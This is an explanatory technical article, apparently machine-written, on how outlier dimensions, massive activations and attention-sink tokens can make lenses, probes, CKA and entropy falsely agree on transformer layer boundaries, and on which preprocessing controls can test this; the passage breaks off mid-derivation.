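# Preprocessing controls for comparing transformer layers

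## How one shared cause can make different tools agree about a transformer's layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a long list of numbers for each token, and revises those lists through a stack of layers. Researchers compare the layers with several kinds of measurement to learn how the work is divided across depth. When different measurements change at the same depth, researchers often take the match as evidence of a border between two stages of processing. However, a few extreme numbers in the data shared by all the measurements can produce the same match. Researchers use preprocessing controls to rule this out. They remove or shrink the suspect numbers, or switch to a measure less sensitive to them, and check whether the measurements still agree.

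### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer through its residual stream: the vector that the model holds for each token, and to which every layer adds its output. If hₗ is a token's state at layer l, the next state is

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where Fₗ stands for whatever the layer computes. The state at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. Nothing in the sum fades by itself; information stays until a later layer writes its negative. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that activations in the stream correlate highly between successive layers, which is what one would expect when each step changes only one term of a long sum.

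Running a model on text yields an array indexed by layer, token and coordinate. Each layer gives a matrix X with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Some studies instead use one row per input, as does *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023). Which control can fix a problem depends on whether the problem is in the rows or the columns.

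### Lenses, probes and geometry measures

A lens turns an intermediate state into a prediction of the next token. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes a state from the middle of the network and treats it as if it were the last one:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W

Here LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W is its output matrix. According to the post, this works because residual connections tend to keep the layers in the same basis. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found the logit lens unreliable on several models and added a trained map for each layer. The tuned lens is LogitLens(Ah + b), with A and b fitted to reproduce the model's final prediction.

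A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from a layer's states. It needs labels fixed in advance, as the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, points out in a teaching chapter, but a lens needs no such labels.

A geometry measure is a number computed from the arrangement of the states. Three of them recur throughout this subject. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by their angle:

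cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares two whole layers, X and Y, on the same tokens. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it, for matrices whose columns have mean zero, as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of tokens that are alike in one layer are alike in the other. Rotating a layer, or multiplying all of it by one number, leaves CKA unchanged, while stretching a single coordinate does not. It can be high even where the same token's vectors in the two layers have a small cosine, as *xKV* (2025) notes in a study of the key-value caches that layers store.

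Matrix-based entropy describes one layer at a time. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the singular values of X,

H(X) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σₖ²

The entropy of the shares is zero when one direction holds everything and log r when r directions hold equal shares. Two common measures of anisotropy, the tendency of states to point the same way, are the largest share, p₁, and the mean cosine between the states of randomly chosen pairs of tokens.

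A layer boundary is a depth at which such a measurement changes abruptly. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides depth into three phases, with borders at roughly 20% and 85% of the layers. *CAST* (2025) derives three phases from a linear analysis, then presents the blocks in a CKA map as validating them. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) examines entropy and CKA transitions side by side in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to pick layers for speculative decoding, a technique for faster text generation.

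### Why the agreement may count for less

Suppose layer 4 writes a huge value into one coordinate. By the update equation, the value stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it. If no layer has done so by layer 10, a lens, a probe and a geometry measure applied there all take in a vector that contains it. If all three readings jump at layer 4, the researcher may have something closer to one observation than three. Such agreement is called a common-cause artifact because it comes from a shared feature of the data rather than from the property under study.

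*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tracks such values through the layers of several models. A block near the start adds them, they dominate the stream through the middle layers, and a block near the end cancels them by adding their opposites. These two changes are enough to divide the layers into early, middle and late stretches, the same layout that the three-phase accounts describe.

The clearest example of a boundary that depends on only a few coordinates comes from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of its states at every pair of layers. Layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such large variance that they dominate the comparison. When these are removed, the layers grow less similar gradually with depth. Belrose and colleagues also applied each tuned lens to other layers and measured how much its predictions worsened. Predictions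 tended to worsen less between layers with more similar covariances (Spearman correlation −0.78). They worsened more when a lens trained on layers with the two coordinates was applied to layers without them than in the reverse direction. The lens results and the covariance comparison therefore agreed, and both depended in part on the same two coordinates. The correlation alone is not enough to determine how large that part was, because nearby layers resemble each other even after the coordinates are removed.

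The overlap can also lie in the formulas. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, show that entropy, effective rank, curvature and several measures of robustness to small changes in the input all relate back to the same table of dot products between rows, XXᵀ. They present this as a unification, and for their purpose it is one. For someone counting independent witnesses it is bad news. CKA uses the same table (after centring), as its expansion in principal components makes plain:

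CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² Σμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components of the two layers, written as unit vectors over tokens, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along them. When one component accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, the sum reduces to (u₁·v₁)², and CKA measures only how closely the two leading components match. If that component also dominates the uncentred data, entropy falls toward zero and p₁ rises toward one.

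Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied this in image-recognition networks, where CKA maps often show a long block of nearly identical layers. The block came from a minority of images with a shared trait, such as a blue background. When they left out the 10% of images with the largest projections on the first component, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. An earlier study of the same blocks, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), had nearly erased them by removing the first component. It also found that each layer inside a block still computes a nonlinear transformation of its input, so high similarity did not mean that the layers were idle. These results show that a minority of inputs can make layers look nearly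 identical under CKA, but they come from vision networks and don't show how often this happens in language models.

A shared cause need not be an artifact. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the middle phase to a few extreme values on one token and regard those values as the mechanism that organises the model's depth. Kornblith and colleagues argue more generally that the scale of directions carries information, because networks trained from different starting points develop similar large components. The evidence needed for a boundary depends on what the boundary is supposed to mean. The extreme values are the evidence for a claim that the first token's state changes character at layer 5, but a claim about how the model processes ordinary words needs support from those words.

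### Four sources that are easy to confuse

A shared mean vector is an offset that is the same in every token's state, so it appears in the column averages of the matrix. Adding it changes the angles between states but not the distances, so it can raise all the cosines together. It doesn't affect linear CKA, which centres the columns first.

An outlier dimension is a single column whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call these columns rogue dimensions and show that one to five of them dominate cosine similarity in the four transformers they tested. They distinguish columns with a large mean from columns with a large variance. A column with a huge but nearly constant value raises all cosines by about the same amount, so the remaining columns still determine which pairs are more alike. A column with a mean near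 zero and enormous variance barely changes the average cosine, but it can almost alone determine which pairs come out as similar.

A massive activation is a single cell of the matrix. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, use the term for a value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four among some 40,000 values in a layer, the largest near 2,000 against a median of about 0.2. All of them were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Tokens like these are usually sink tokens, which draw much of the model's attention but carry little meaning. The cause is therefore confined to a few rows, and those rows hardly vary with the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's state becomes highly consistent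 across inputs at the layer where the massive activation appears.

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations and outlier dimensions occupy different coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They looked for outlier dimensions as columns with large values across many tokens and layers, and found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. Massive activations are easy to mistake for outlier dimensions because they keep to fixed coordinates.

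A dominant direction is a principal component that holds most of a layer's variance. It may mix hundreds of coordinates, so it need not correspond to a single row or column. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. This implies that a dominant direction does not have to line up with a coordinate, although outlier dimensions suggest that trained models often favour particular coordinates.

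The four overlap in practice. A column with extreme variance is also a dominant direction, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single enormous row always creates one. The block that Nguyen and colleagues studied came from rows, although it first looked like an effect of directions.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each have 768 coordinates, the width of the smallest GPT-2. Both have the value 60 in one coordinate, and their other 767 values are unrelated random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The shared coordinate adds 3,600 to the dot product, and the rest add noise of about ±28. Each vector has a squared length of about 3,600 + 767, so the cosine is about 3,600/4,367, or 0.82. Without the shared value, it would be within a few hundredths of zero.

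The shared coordinate also affects the logit lens. LayerNorm divides each state by its own standard deviation, here about 2.4. Before any learned rescaling, the output matrix therefore receives a shared coordinate of about 25 and 767 others shrunk to a typical size of 0.42.

Over 10,000 tokens, shared signal of the same total strength can be distributed differently. The values below are calculated from the formulas, assuming two layers of width 768 that are otherwise independent.

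| What both layers share | Mean cosine of random token pairs | Linear CKA between the layers | Entropy of each layer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.07 | 6.6 |
| 60 in one coordinate of every token | 0.82 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| +60 or −60, depending on the token, in one coordinate | 0.00 | above 0.99 | 1.6 |
| +60 or −60, depending on the token, along a direction spread over all coordinates | 0.00 | above 0.99 | 1.6 |
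| 6,000 in one coordinate of a single token | 0.00 | above 0.99 | 1.6 |

Mean cosine detects only the constant offset, the one case that CKA misses. Entropy drops by the same amount in every case. High CKA together with low entropy could therefore come from a column, a direction in which no coordinate stands out, or one token in ten thousand.

### The question and the five controls

For any reported boundary or similarity, then, one has to ask whether it remains after the suspected cause is gone, and whether the removal itself shaped the answer. Researchers have five main controls:

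- Excluding sink tokens deletes the rows of the first token and others like it before computing any measure.
- Removing outlier dimensions or dominant directions deletes the offending columns, or projects the data off its leading principal components.
- Standardization subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have the same spread.
- Whitening applies a linear map that gives the data identity covariance, so that every direction has equal variance.
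- Rank-based and other robust measures leave the data alone and change the comparison, for instance to one that uses only the order of the values.

All five controls can alter more than the suspected cause. For example, if a researcher chooses which columns to delete separately at each layer, the deletion itself will make neighbouring layers differ wherever the choice changes, and a new boundary may appear there. A random-removal baseline measures the effect of deletion itself by repeating the analysis after deleting the same number of randomly chosen columns or tokens. Null calibration rescales a similarity score using the scores obtained after shuffling how inputs are paired between the two layers. The CKA score of 0.07 for two unrelated layers in the table is one such chance value, and it grows as the number of tokens shrinks.

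## Which controls can change which tools

When a researcher reports that a layer boundary survived standardization, the survival is meant as evidence. Whether it is evidence depends on the tool, because some tools give the same output before and after certain controls, whatever the data. The argument has four steps:

1. A result favours one explanation over another only if the two explanations give it different probabilities.
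2. Some controls cannot alter the output of some tools.
3. With such a pair, the result is certain to survive, whether an artifact produced it or the model's processing did.
4. The survival therefore favours neither explanation.

Only step 2 needs checking case by case. One could also object to step 4 that it is reassuring when a control cannot change a tool's result. If rescaling coordinates cannot change a probe's accuracy, then unequal scales cannot have produced that accuracy. But the algebra shows this before anyone runs the control, and it does not rule out other artifacts, since an outlier dimension may carry the label in its values whatever their scale.

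A control must be able to change a tool's result to be informative, but that is not enough. Subtracting the mean can lower a cosine, but it does not affect a coordinate with zero mean and very large variance. A control that is certain to destroy a result is as uninformative as one that cannot change it. For example, full whitening gives every layer the maximum matrix-based entropy.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test that had lost its power in a related way. The test measured how much of a direction lies inside a subspace of moral content in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the token where the model decides whether to refuse. Moral directions left out of the fit, which should score high, scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions with the same covariance as the data had a 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score for another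 direction therefore could not show that it lay outside the subspace. Standardization did not fix the test, because the random value was still 0.52.

### The table

The entries below assume that the researcher applies the control to stored states and then refits the probe or tuned lens. The logit lens needs no fitting. Standardization has two rows because its two parts behave differently. "Regularisation" covers a penalty on the weights, early stopping, and anything else that prevents a fit from reaching its optimum.

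| Control | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Linear probe | Mean cosine | Linear CKA | Matrix-based entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding sink tokens | cannot change | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Removing coordinates or directions | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Subtracting each coordinate's mean | can change | changes only through regularisation | changes only through regularisation | can change | cannot change | can change |
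| Dividing by each standard deviation | can change | changes only through regularisation | changes only through regularisation | can change | can change | can change |
| Whitening | can change | changes only through regularisation | changes only through regularisation | can change | can change | can change |

"Can change" means that the control changes the tool's output for at least some data. The logit lens processes each token separately, so leaving out the first token cannot change the prediction for the tenth, but it can change an average over tokens. Rank-based measures have no row because they replace a geometry measure. Their output stays the same under any change that keeps the order of the values they compare.

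The entropy entries assume uncentred states, as in the definition given earlier, so a researcher who centres first has already applied the control in the third row. The participation ratio, a close relative of entropy, shows how large the effect of the fourth row can be. It is defined as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components, and it equals k when k directions share the variance equally. Reblitz-Richardson found that standardization raised it from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 43 to 94 in OLMo. The paper asks that a sound test give the same verdict on raw and standardized states, and OLMo met this condition. That agreement is somewhat informative because standardization more than doubled OLMo's participation ratio.

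Other similarity measures would need their own columns. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the most strongly correlated combinations of coordinates in two layers. Klabunde and colleagues list it as unaffected by any invertible affine map, so none of the last three rows can change it. SVCCA, a variant that first discards the small principal components, loses this property because rescaling a coordinate can change which components are small. Kornblith and colleagues found that attention and feed-forward sublayers in transformers differed in the scale of their features, and that CCA missed this difference because of its invariance.

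### Probes and tuned lenses

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from a state h. Suppose a control replaces h with

h′ = Mh + c

where M is an invertible matrix. Standardization has this form with M diagonal, and so does whitening with a full matrix, provided that it keeps every direction. Now take a probe with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and intercept b′ = b − w′·c. Its score on the new state is

w′·h′ + b′ = w·h + w′·c + b − w′·c = w·h + b

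For every probe available before the control, there is thus a probe afterwards that gives the same score on every token, and vice versa. The control therefore doesn't change the lowest achievable loss, or the best probe's predictions if there is only one best probe. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023), a study of how image classifiers' features cluster, makes the same observation about the minimum loss of a linear probe and notes that cosine similarity does change.

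Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, treat this stability as a requirement for probes. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models with linear readouts give identical output scores, an invertible linear map connects their last hidden states. A property that a probe finds in only one of the models would then be an artifact of the coordinates. The proof covers only the last hidden state, so it does not settle whether Kornblith and colleagues are right that scale is meaningful in the middle of a network.

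A change of coordinates cancels out only if the probe family contains the matching transformed version of every probe. Probes limited to a few coordinates don't meet this condition, because whitening can spread a property from one coordinate over hundreds. Lee and Kondor checked this with quadratic probes by changing the coordinates and transforming each probe to match. Unrestricted probes reproduced their original scores to machine precision, but sparse probes did not.

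A penalty breaks the equivalence too. The usual L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. To move the score by one unit per standard deviation, a coordinate with standard deviation 60 needs a weight of only 1/60, which adds 1/3,600 to the penalty, while an ordinary coordinate with standard deviation 1 adds 1. The penalty therefore barely limits the use of outlier dimensions, and standardization removes this advantage. According to *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), L1 and L2 penalties generally lack the invariance of plain fitting because they pull the weights toward a fixed point. Subtracting the mean requires only the intercept to change, so it doesn't affect even a penalized probe's predictions if the penalty excludes the intercept.

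The optimiser can have the same effect without a penalty. As Kornblith and colleagues note, gradient descent first learns along the directions with the largest variance, so a fit that stops early depends on the scale of its input. Scale matters particularly for probes because a state often has more coordinates than the training set has examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training labels perfectly, and the scale of the coordinates affects which one the optimiser reaches.

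The algebra for a refitted tuned lens, LogitLens(Ah + b), is nearly the same. After the control, A′ = AM⁻¹ and b′ = b − AM⁻¹c give the same vector, so the predictions are identical. In practice, Belrose and colleagues start each A at the identity, apply a weight decay of 0.001 and train for 250 steps. The identity is a suitable starting point if the states are already in roughly the right units for the output matrix. Standardization makes this less true, and a short training run may not correct the mismatch.

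Some newer lenses are too restricted in form to absorb the control. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by restricting A to the identity plus a low-rank matrix, with rank 64 by default. Standardization rescales thousands of coordinates by different factors, and a rank-64 correction generally cannot undo that. It could come close if the control rescaled only five coordinates, because undoing that would raise the required rank by at most five. For a lens restricted in this way, the entries in the last two rows become "can change".

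To find out whether a refit has absorbed a control, a researcher should compare predictions rather than matrices, because quite different matrices can evidently give similar predictions. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a rank-64 lens whose final-layer error was within 7% of the full lens's. Cutting the full lens's learned correction down to rank 64 instead raised the error by 54%.

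### Linear CKA when one coordinate dominates

Linear CKA already centres its columns, so subtracting the mean beforehand changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the result, because CKA gives more weight to columns with more variance.

When one principal component holds nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA reduces to (u₁·v₁)², as its expansion showed. Suppose that component is a single coordinate, whose centred columns are x in one layer and y in the other. Then u₁ is x/‖x‖ and v₁ is y/‖y‖, so that in the limit

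CKA → (x·y)² / (‖x‖² ‖y‖²) = r²

where r is the correlation of that one coordinate between the two layers. The limit can inflate or hide similarity. If the coordinate passes through the residual stream unchanged, CKA approaches 1 even when the layers share nothing else. If r is 0.5, CKA approaches 0.25 even when all the other coordinates are identical.

How close real layers come to the limit depends on the dominant coordinate's share of the variance, p, and on how evenly the rest is spread. Suppose two layers share the coordinate exactly and are otherwise unrelated, and the remaining variance has participation ratio k. With enough tokens to make chance similarity negligible,

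CKA = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/k)

| Share of variance in the shared coordinate | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 32% | 0.69 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 59% | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The shares in the table are measured values. Reblitz-Richardson found 59% of the variance in coordinate 458 of Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in coordinate 788 of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4% in the largest coordinate of OLMo. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about 9% across models, with a range of 1% to 17%. One coordinate can therefore determine CKA in some models and have little influence in others, so the researcher has to measure the share first. Qwen's participation ratio of 1.0 implies that a single direction holds nearly all the variance, although the largest coordinate holds only 59%. That direction must include other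 coordinates, and it would still dominate after someone deleted coordinate 458.

Researchers also have to choose which coordinates to remove by a property that affects CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models react to altered inputs, removes the five coordinates with the highest variance, which CKA weights most heavily, before computing CKA. *LastOPD* (2026), on training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's internal states, removes the top 1% by average absolute value, which can include coordinates that are huge but almost constant. Centring already reduces these to nearly zero, so removing them can hardly lower CKA, and a high score afterwards doesn't show that the similarity is robust.

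### Removing a large coordinate before the logit lens

Many current models use RMS normalisation in place of LayerNorm. It divides a state x with d coordinates by

rms(x) = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) sets out (ε is a tiny constant). Every coordinate contributes to the divisor, so a change to one coordinate affects the contribution of all the others.

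Take a state with 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 have size about 1 and one has the value 300. Its divisor is

√((4,095 + 90,000)/4,096) ≈ 4.79

At the output matrix, the ordinary coordinates are therefore about 0.21 of their original size, and the large one is about 62.6. If a researcher sets the large coordinate to zero, the divisor falls to almost exactly 1, and the other coordinates contribute about 4.8 times as much to the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

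Removing the large coordinate makes the prediction sharper but doesn't necessarily change the top token. Suppose the coordinate adds the same amount to every token's logit. This addition doesn't affect the probabilities, so removing it keeps the tokens in the same order, and only the gaps between their logits grow. If two tokens are 0.5 apart and no other token matters, the leader has a probability of 62%. After the removal, the gap is 2.4 and the leader has 92%. The entropy of the prediction falls, and its distance from the model's final prediction also changes. A researcher who plots either quantity against depth could see a jump at the layer where the large coordinate appears, even if the top token stays the same.

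Removing the large coordinate changes the top prediction only if that coordinate favours some tokens over others by enough. If its output weights, with γ included, differ by 0.01 between tokens A and B, it contributes 0.626 to A's lead. If A's total lead was 0.5, the other coordinates together put B ahead by 0.126, and after removal and renormalization B leads by about 0.6.

Two checks separate the effects. One is to report both the probability-based measure and how often the top token changes. The other is to zero the coordinate but keep the old divisor, which removes the coordinate's own contribution without rescaling the others.

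The factor of 4.8 is specific to this example. If ordinary coordinates have size 1, a large value m gives a factor of about √(1 + m²/d), so m = 40 at the same width d gives only 1.18. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maxima of 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, but around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When such a large value occurs only on a sink token, the sharpening affects only the lens's prediction for that token.

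### Frozen tools, refitted tools and the forward pass

A researcher can apply the same control in three ways, each of which answers a different question. Applying it to stored states while keeping the tool frozen tests whether that tool relied on what the control removed. Applying it to stored states and refitting the tool tests whether a new tool of the same kind can still find the information. Applying it inside the forward pass makes the later layers compute with the altered state, which tests whether the model needed what the control removed.

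The "only through regularisation" entries apply only to refitted tools. A frozen probe will often fail on standardized states because its weights were fitted to the original units, so the failure is not evidence about the layer. The logit lens is always frozen, so standardization or whitening can also change its output drastically.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) show how much the results of frozen and refitted probes can differ. At each layer of four open models, they estimated a subspace that captures how a state moves when the same mathematics problem appears in another language. Linear probes on the stored states identified which of eleven languages the prompt was in every time. The researchers then removed the subspace from those states and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language.

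After Punglia and colleagues removed ten directions, the frozen probe's accuracy fell to 0.925 at layer 16 of R1-Distill-7B, yet it was 0.995 after they removed a hundred. In the other three models, frozen-probe accuracy was 0.296 to 0.494 after they removed ten directions. The retrained probes scored at least 0.997 in every model and setting, which rules out a conclusion someone might draw from the frozen results alone, that ten directions held most of the language information in those three models.

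Much of the design is sound. Punglia and colleagues kept all translations of a problem in the same cross-validation fold, so no probe was tested on a problem it had been trained on in another language. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.09, which is chance for eleven languages. Removing random directions left accuracy at 1.000. However, removing ten high-variance directions found without language labels cut frozen accuracy to between 0.186 and 0.364 in the three sensitive models, so a drop in the frozen probe's accuracy does not show that the removed directions are about language.

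Some details limit what the numbers mean. The removal formula is

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

where the columns of U span the subspace and λ is the strength. For any λ below 1 this map is invertible, as Punglia and colleagues point out themselves. A retrained probe's success at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 therefore belongs with the "only through regularisation" entries, and only the full removal is a test. The probes did carry an L2 penalty, on unscaled states, so standardization could have altered their results.

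The formula also projects the whole state rather than its deviation from the average, which shifts each language's score by a constant. A retrained probe can correct for this by adjusting its intercept, but a frozen probe's intercept is fixed. These shifts might push the frozen probe toward the wrong language at rank 10 and partly cancel at rank 100, which would explain why removing more directions did less harm.

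The subspaces came from MATH problems, while the probes were trained on MGSM problems. At rank 10, the simpler of the two methods captures every difference among the eleven languages' average states in MATH. If those averages had come from the probe's own training states, removing the subspace would have made them equal, and no linear probe could have reached a better training loss than a constant guess. The survival of language information therefore shows that these subspaces did not contain all of it in new problems, not that ten directions are always too few. The retrained probes were also nearly perfect, so their results could not show whether some language information had been lost.

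Punglia and colleagues edited the stored states one layer at a time and did not pass the edited states on to later layers, so the probes do not show what the model uses. To test that, they ran separate experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, editing many layers while the model processed the prompt. The edit that raised accuracy most, from 62.8% to 65.75%, also cut the share of answers in the requested language from 99.8% to 80.6%. Language had remained almost perfectly readable in the stored states, but editing related directions in the running model changed the language of many answers. The two experiments are not directly comparable because the edits to the running model weakened the directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in the upper ones.

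*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a starker example of removal inside the forward pass. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words, has one channel with persistently high values at every position. Pruning this channel made the model generate repetitive loops, while pruning the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems. LLaDA's collapse shows that the model depends on the channel. It does not show whether the channel created a boundary in the intact model's CKA map, because any boundary measured after pruning would describe the broken model instead.

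## Excluding attention-sink tokens

Excluding sink tokens removes little data, since a text of a thousand tokens may contain only one or two of them. It can still have a very large effect, because a single sink token's row can account for more than 99% of the state matrix's squared norm. Using the control well requires knowing which tokens' rows become this large, at which layers, and whether the model depends on those tokens.

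### How a token acquires a massive activation

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token, and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. Massive activations usually come from the feed-forward part of an early layer. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, layer 2 of Llama 2 7B produces them and layer 31 of 32 cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, layer 7 produces them and layers 35 and 36 cancel them. The layers in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the values hardly change. Sun and colleagues found that the largest value in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

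The first token is the most reliable carrier of massive activations because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map can move its representation toward values that trigger the feed-forward part. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary developed massive activations in first position. Full stops and line breaks are in a similar position because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

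Three papers from 2026 agree that an early feed-forward part is involved but disagree about what triggers it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* derives a formula for Llama 2 7B, in which the output in an affected coordinate k is roughly

F_k(h) ≈ λ_k (s·h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and λ_k is very large. Because s is shared, the coordinates spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. The formula assumes that SiLU, a function inside the feed-forward part that pushes negative numbers toward zero, leaves the first token's values almost unchanged.

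Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption in six models and found that it roughly held only in LLaMA-2-7B. In that model, the values before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They instead attribute the trigger to a single input coordinate, which in LLaMA-3.2-1B is coordinate 894. Its value is about 8.8 on the first token, while every other coordinate stays below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the layer random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

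The two accounts are similar, since a single coordinate is also a direction and Mao and colleagues likewise derive an output that grows with the square of the input. They differ over whether the input's sign matters. The expression (s·h)² is the same for h and −h, but the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B disappeared when Mao and colleagues forced coordinate 894 to a strongly negative value. The earlier paper presented its formula for Llama 2 7B and noted that other models differ in the details, so the dispute is mostly about how far the formula generalises.

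*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes the growth of massive activations to the combined effect of the feed-forward part and the normalisation step before it. The normalisation step has unusually large weights on some coordinates, the first token's representation is concentrated on those coordinates, and the feed-forward part then amplifies it. The paper places this process in one layer per model. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B grow in more than one stage, so they don't always emerge at a single depth.

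The accounts also differ on how the norm gap between the first token and the others closes. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that late layers subtract the extreme values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues emphasise that the other tokens catch up, with their average norm starting to rise at 40% to 60% of depth while the first token's norm levels off or falls. Both can be true, since the first paper tracks the largest coordinates and the second tracks the length of the whole vector. Gemma 7B is an exception because its first token already has a large norm after the embedding, and the gap opens because the other tokens' norms shrink.

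### Sinks and massive activations can come apart

A sink is a pattern in the attention weights, while a massive activation is a value in the residual stream. If aₜₖ is the attention that token t pays to token k in one head, the sink score of token k in a text of T tokens is

sₖ = (1/T) Σₜ aₜₖ

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report the sink rate, the share of heads in a layer for which the first token's score is at least 0.3. Such measures often rise together with massive activations, but training choices can change one without the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7B models from scratch under different settings, with these results (lower perplexity means better prediction):

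| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which bounds each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

With DynamicTanh, sinks became more common while the largest activation fell by 96%. Without weight decay, sinks became less common while the largest activation tripled.

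Changing a trained model gives similar results. When Mao and colleagues suppressed the massive activations of LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46, which is still almost half. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an earlier experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate shared across attention heads reduced the massive activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token, compared with 46.7% without a gate. In Rizwan and colleagues' own four models, massive activations and first-token attention also changed independently, but these models have only about one million parameters each and are weak evidence about large ones.

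Rows with large norms can dominate geometry measures such as CKA and matrix-based entropy. A sink token with an ordinary norm draws attention but doesn't dominate these measures, so deleting it removes one token among many without correcting any distortion.

### Why one large row lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a large enough row must produce a dominant singular value. Let x₀ be the first token's state and M its squared norm, and let R be the sum of the squared norms of all the other rows. The alignment α measures how much of R lies along the direction of x₀:

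α = (1/R) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀. The theorem states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value of X is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v. When v points in the direction of x₀, the first row contributes M to ‖Xv‖² and each other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, for a total of M + αR. The largest squared singular value is therefore at least M + αR.

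The squared norm of the whole matrix is M + R. With c = M/R, the top component's share therefore satisfies

p₁ ≥ p = (c + α)/(c + 1)

and the entropy of a matrix of rank r satisfies

H(X) ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

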